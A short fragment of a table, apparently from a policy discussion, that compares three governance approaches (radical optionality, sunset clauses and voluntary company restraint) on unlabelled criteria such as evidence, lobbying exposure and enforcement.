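| Radical optionality | Little at first, because gathering it is the aim | Moderate | Low at first, but may grow | Little until the government acts |
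| Sunset clauses | Evidence of how the law has worked | Lobbying at every renewal | Limited in time but not in scope | None of their own |
| Voluntary restraint | Mostly in the company's hands already | High, because the company sets the terms | None | Weak if rivals carry on |
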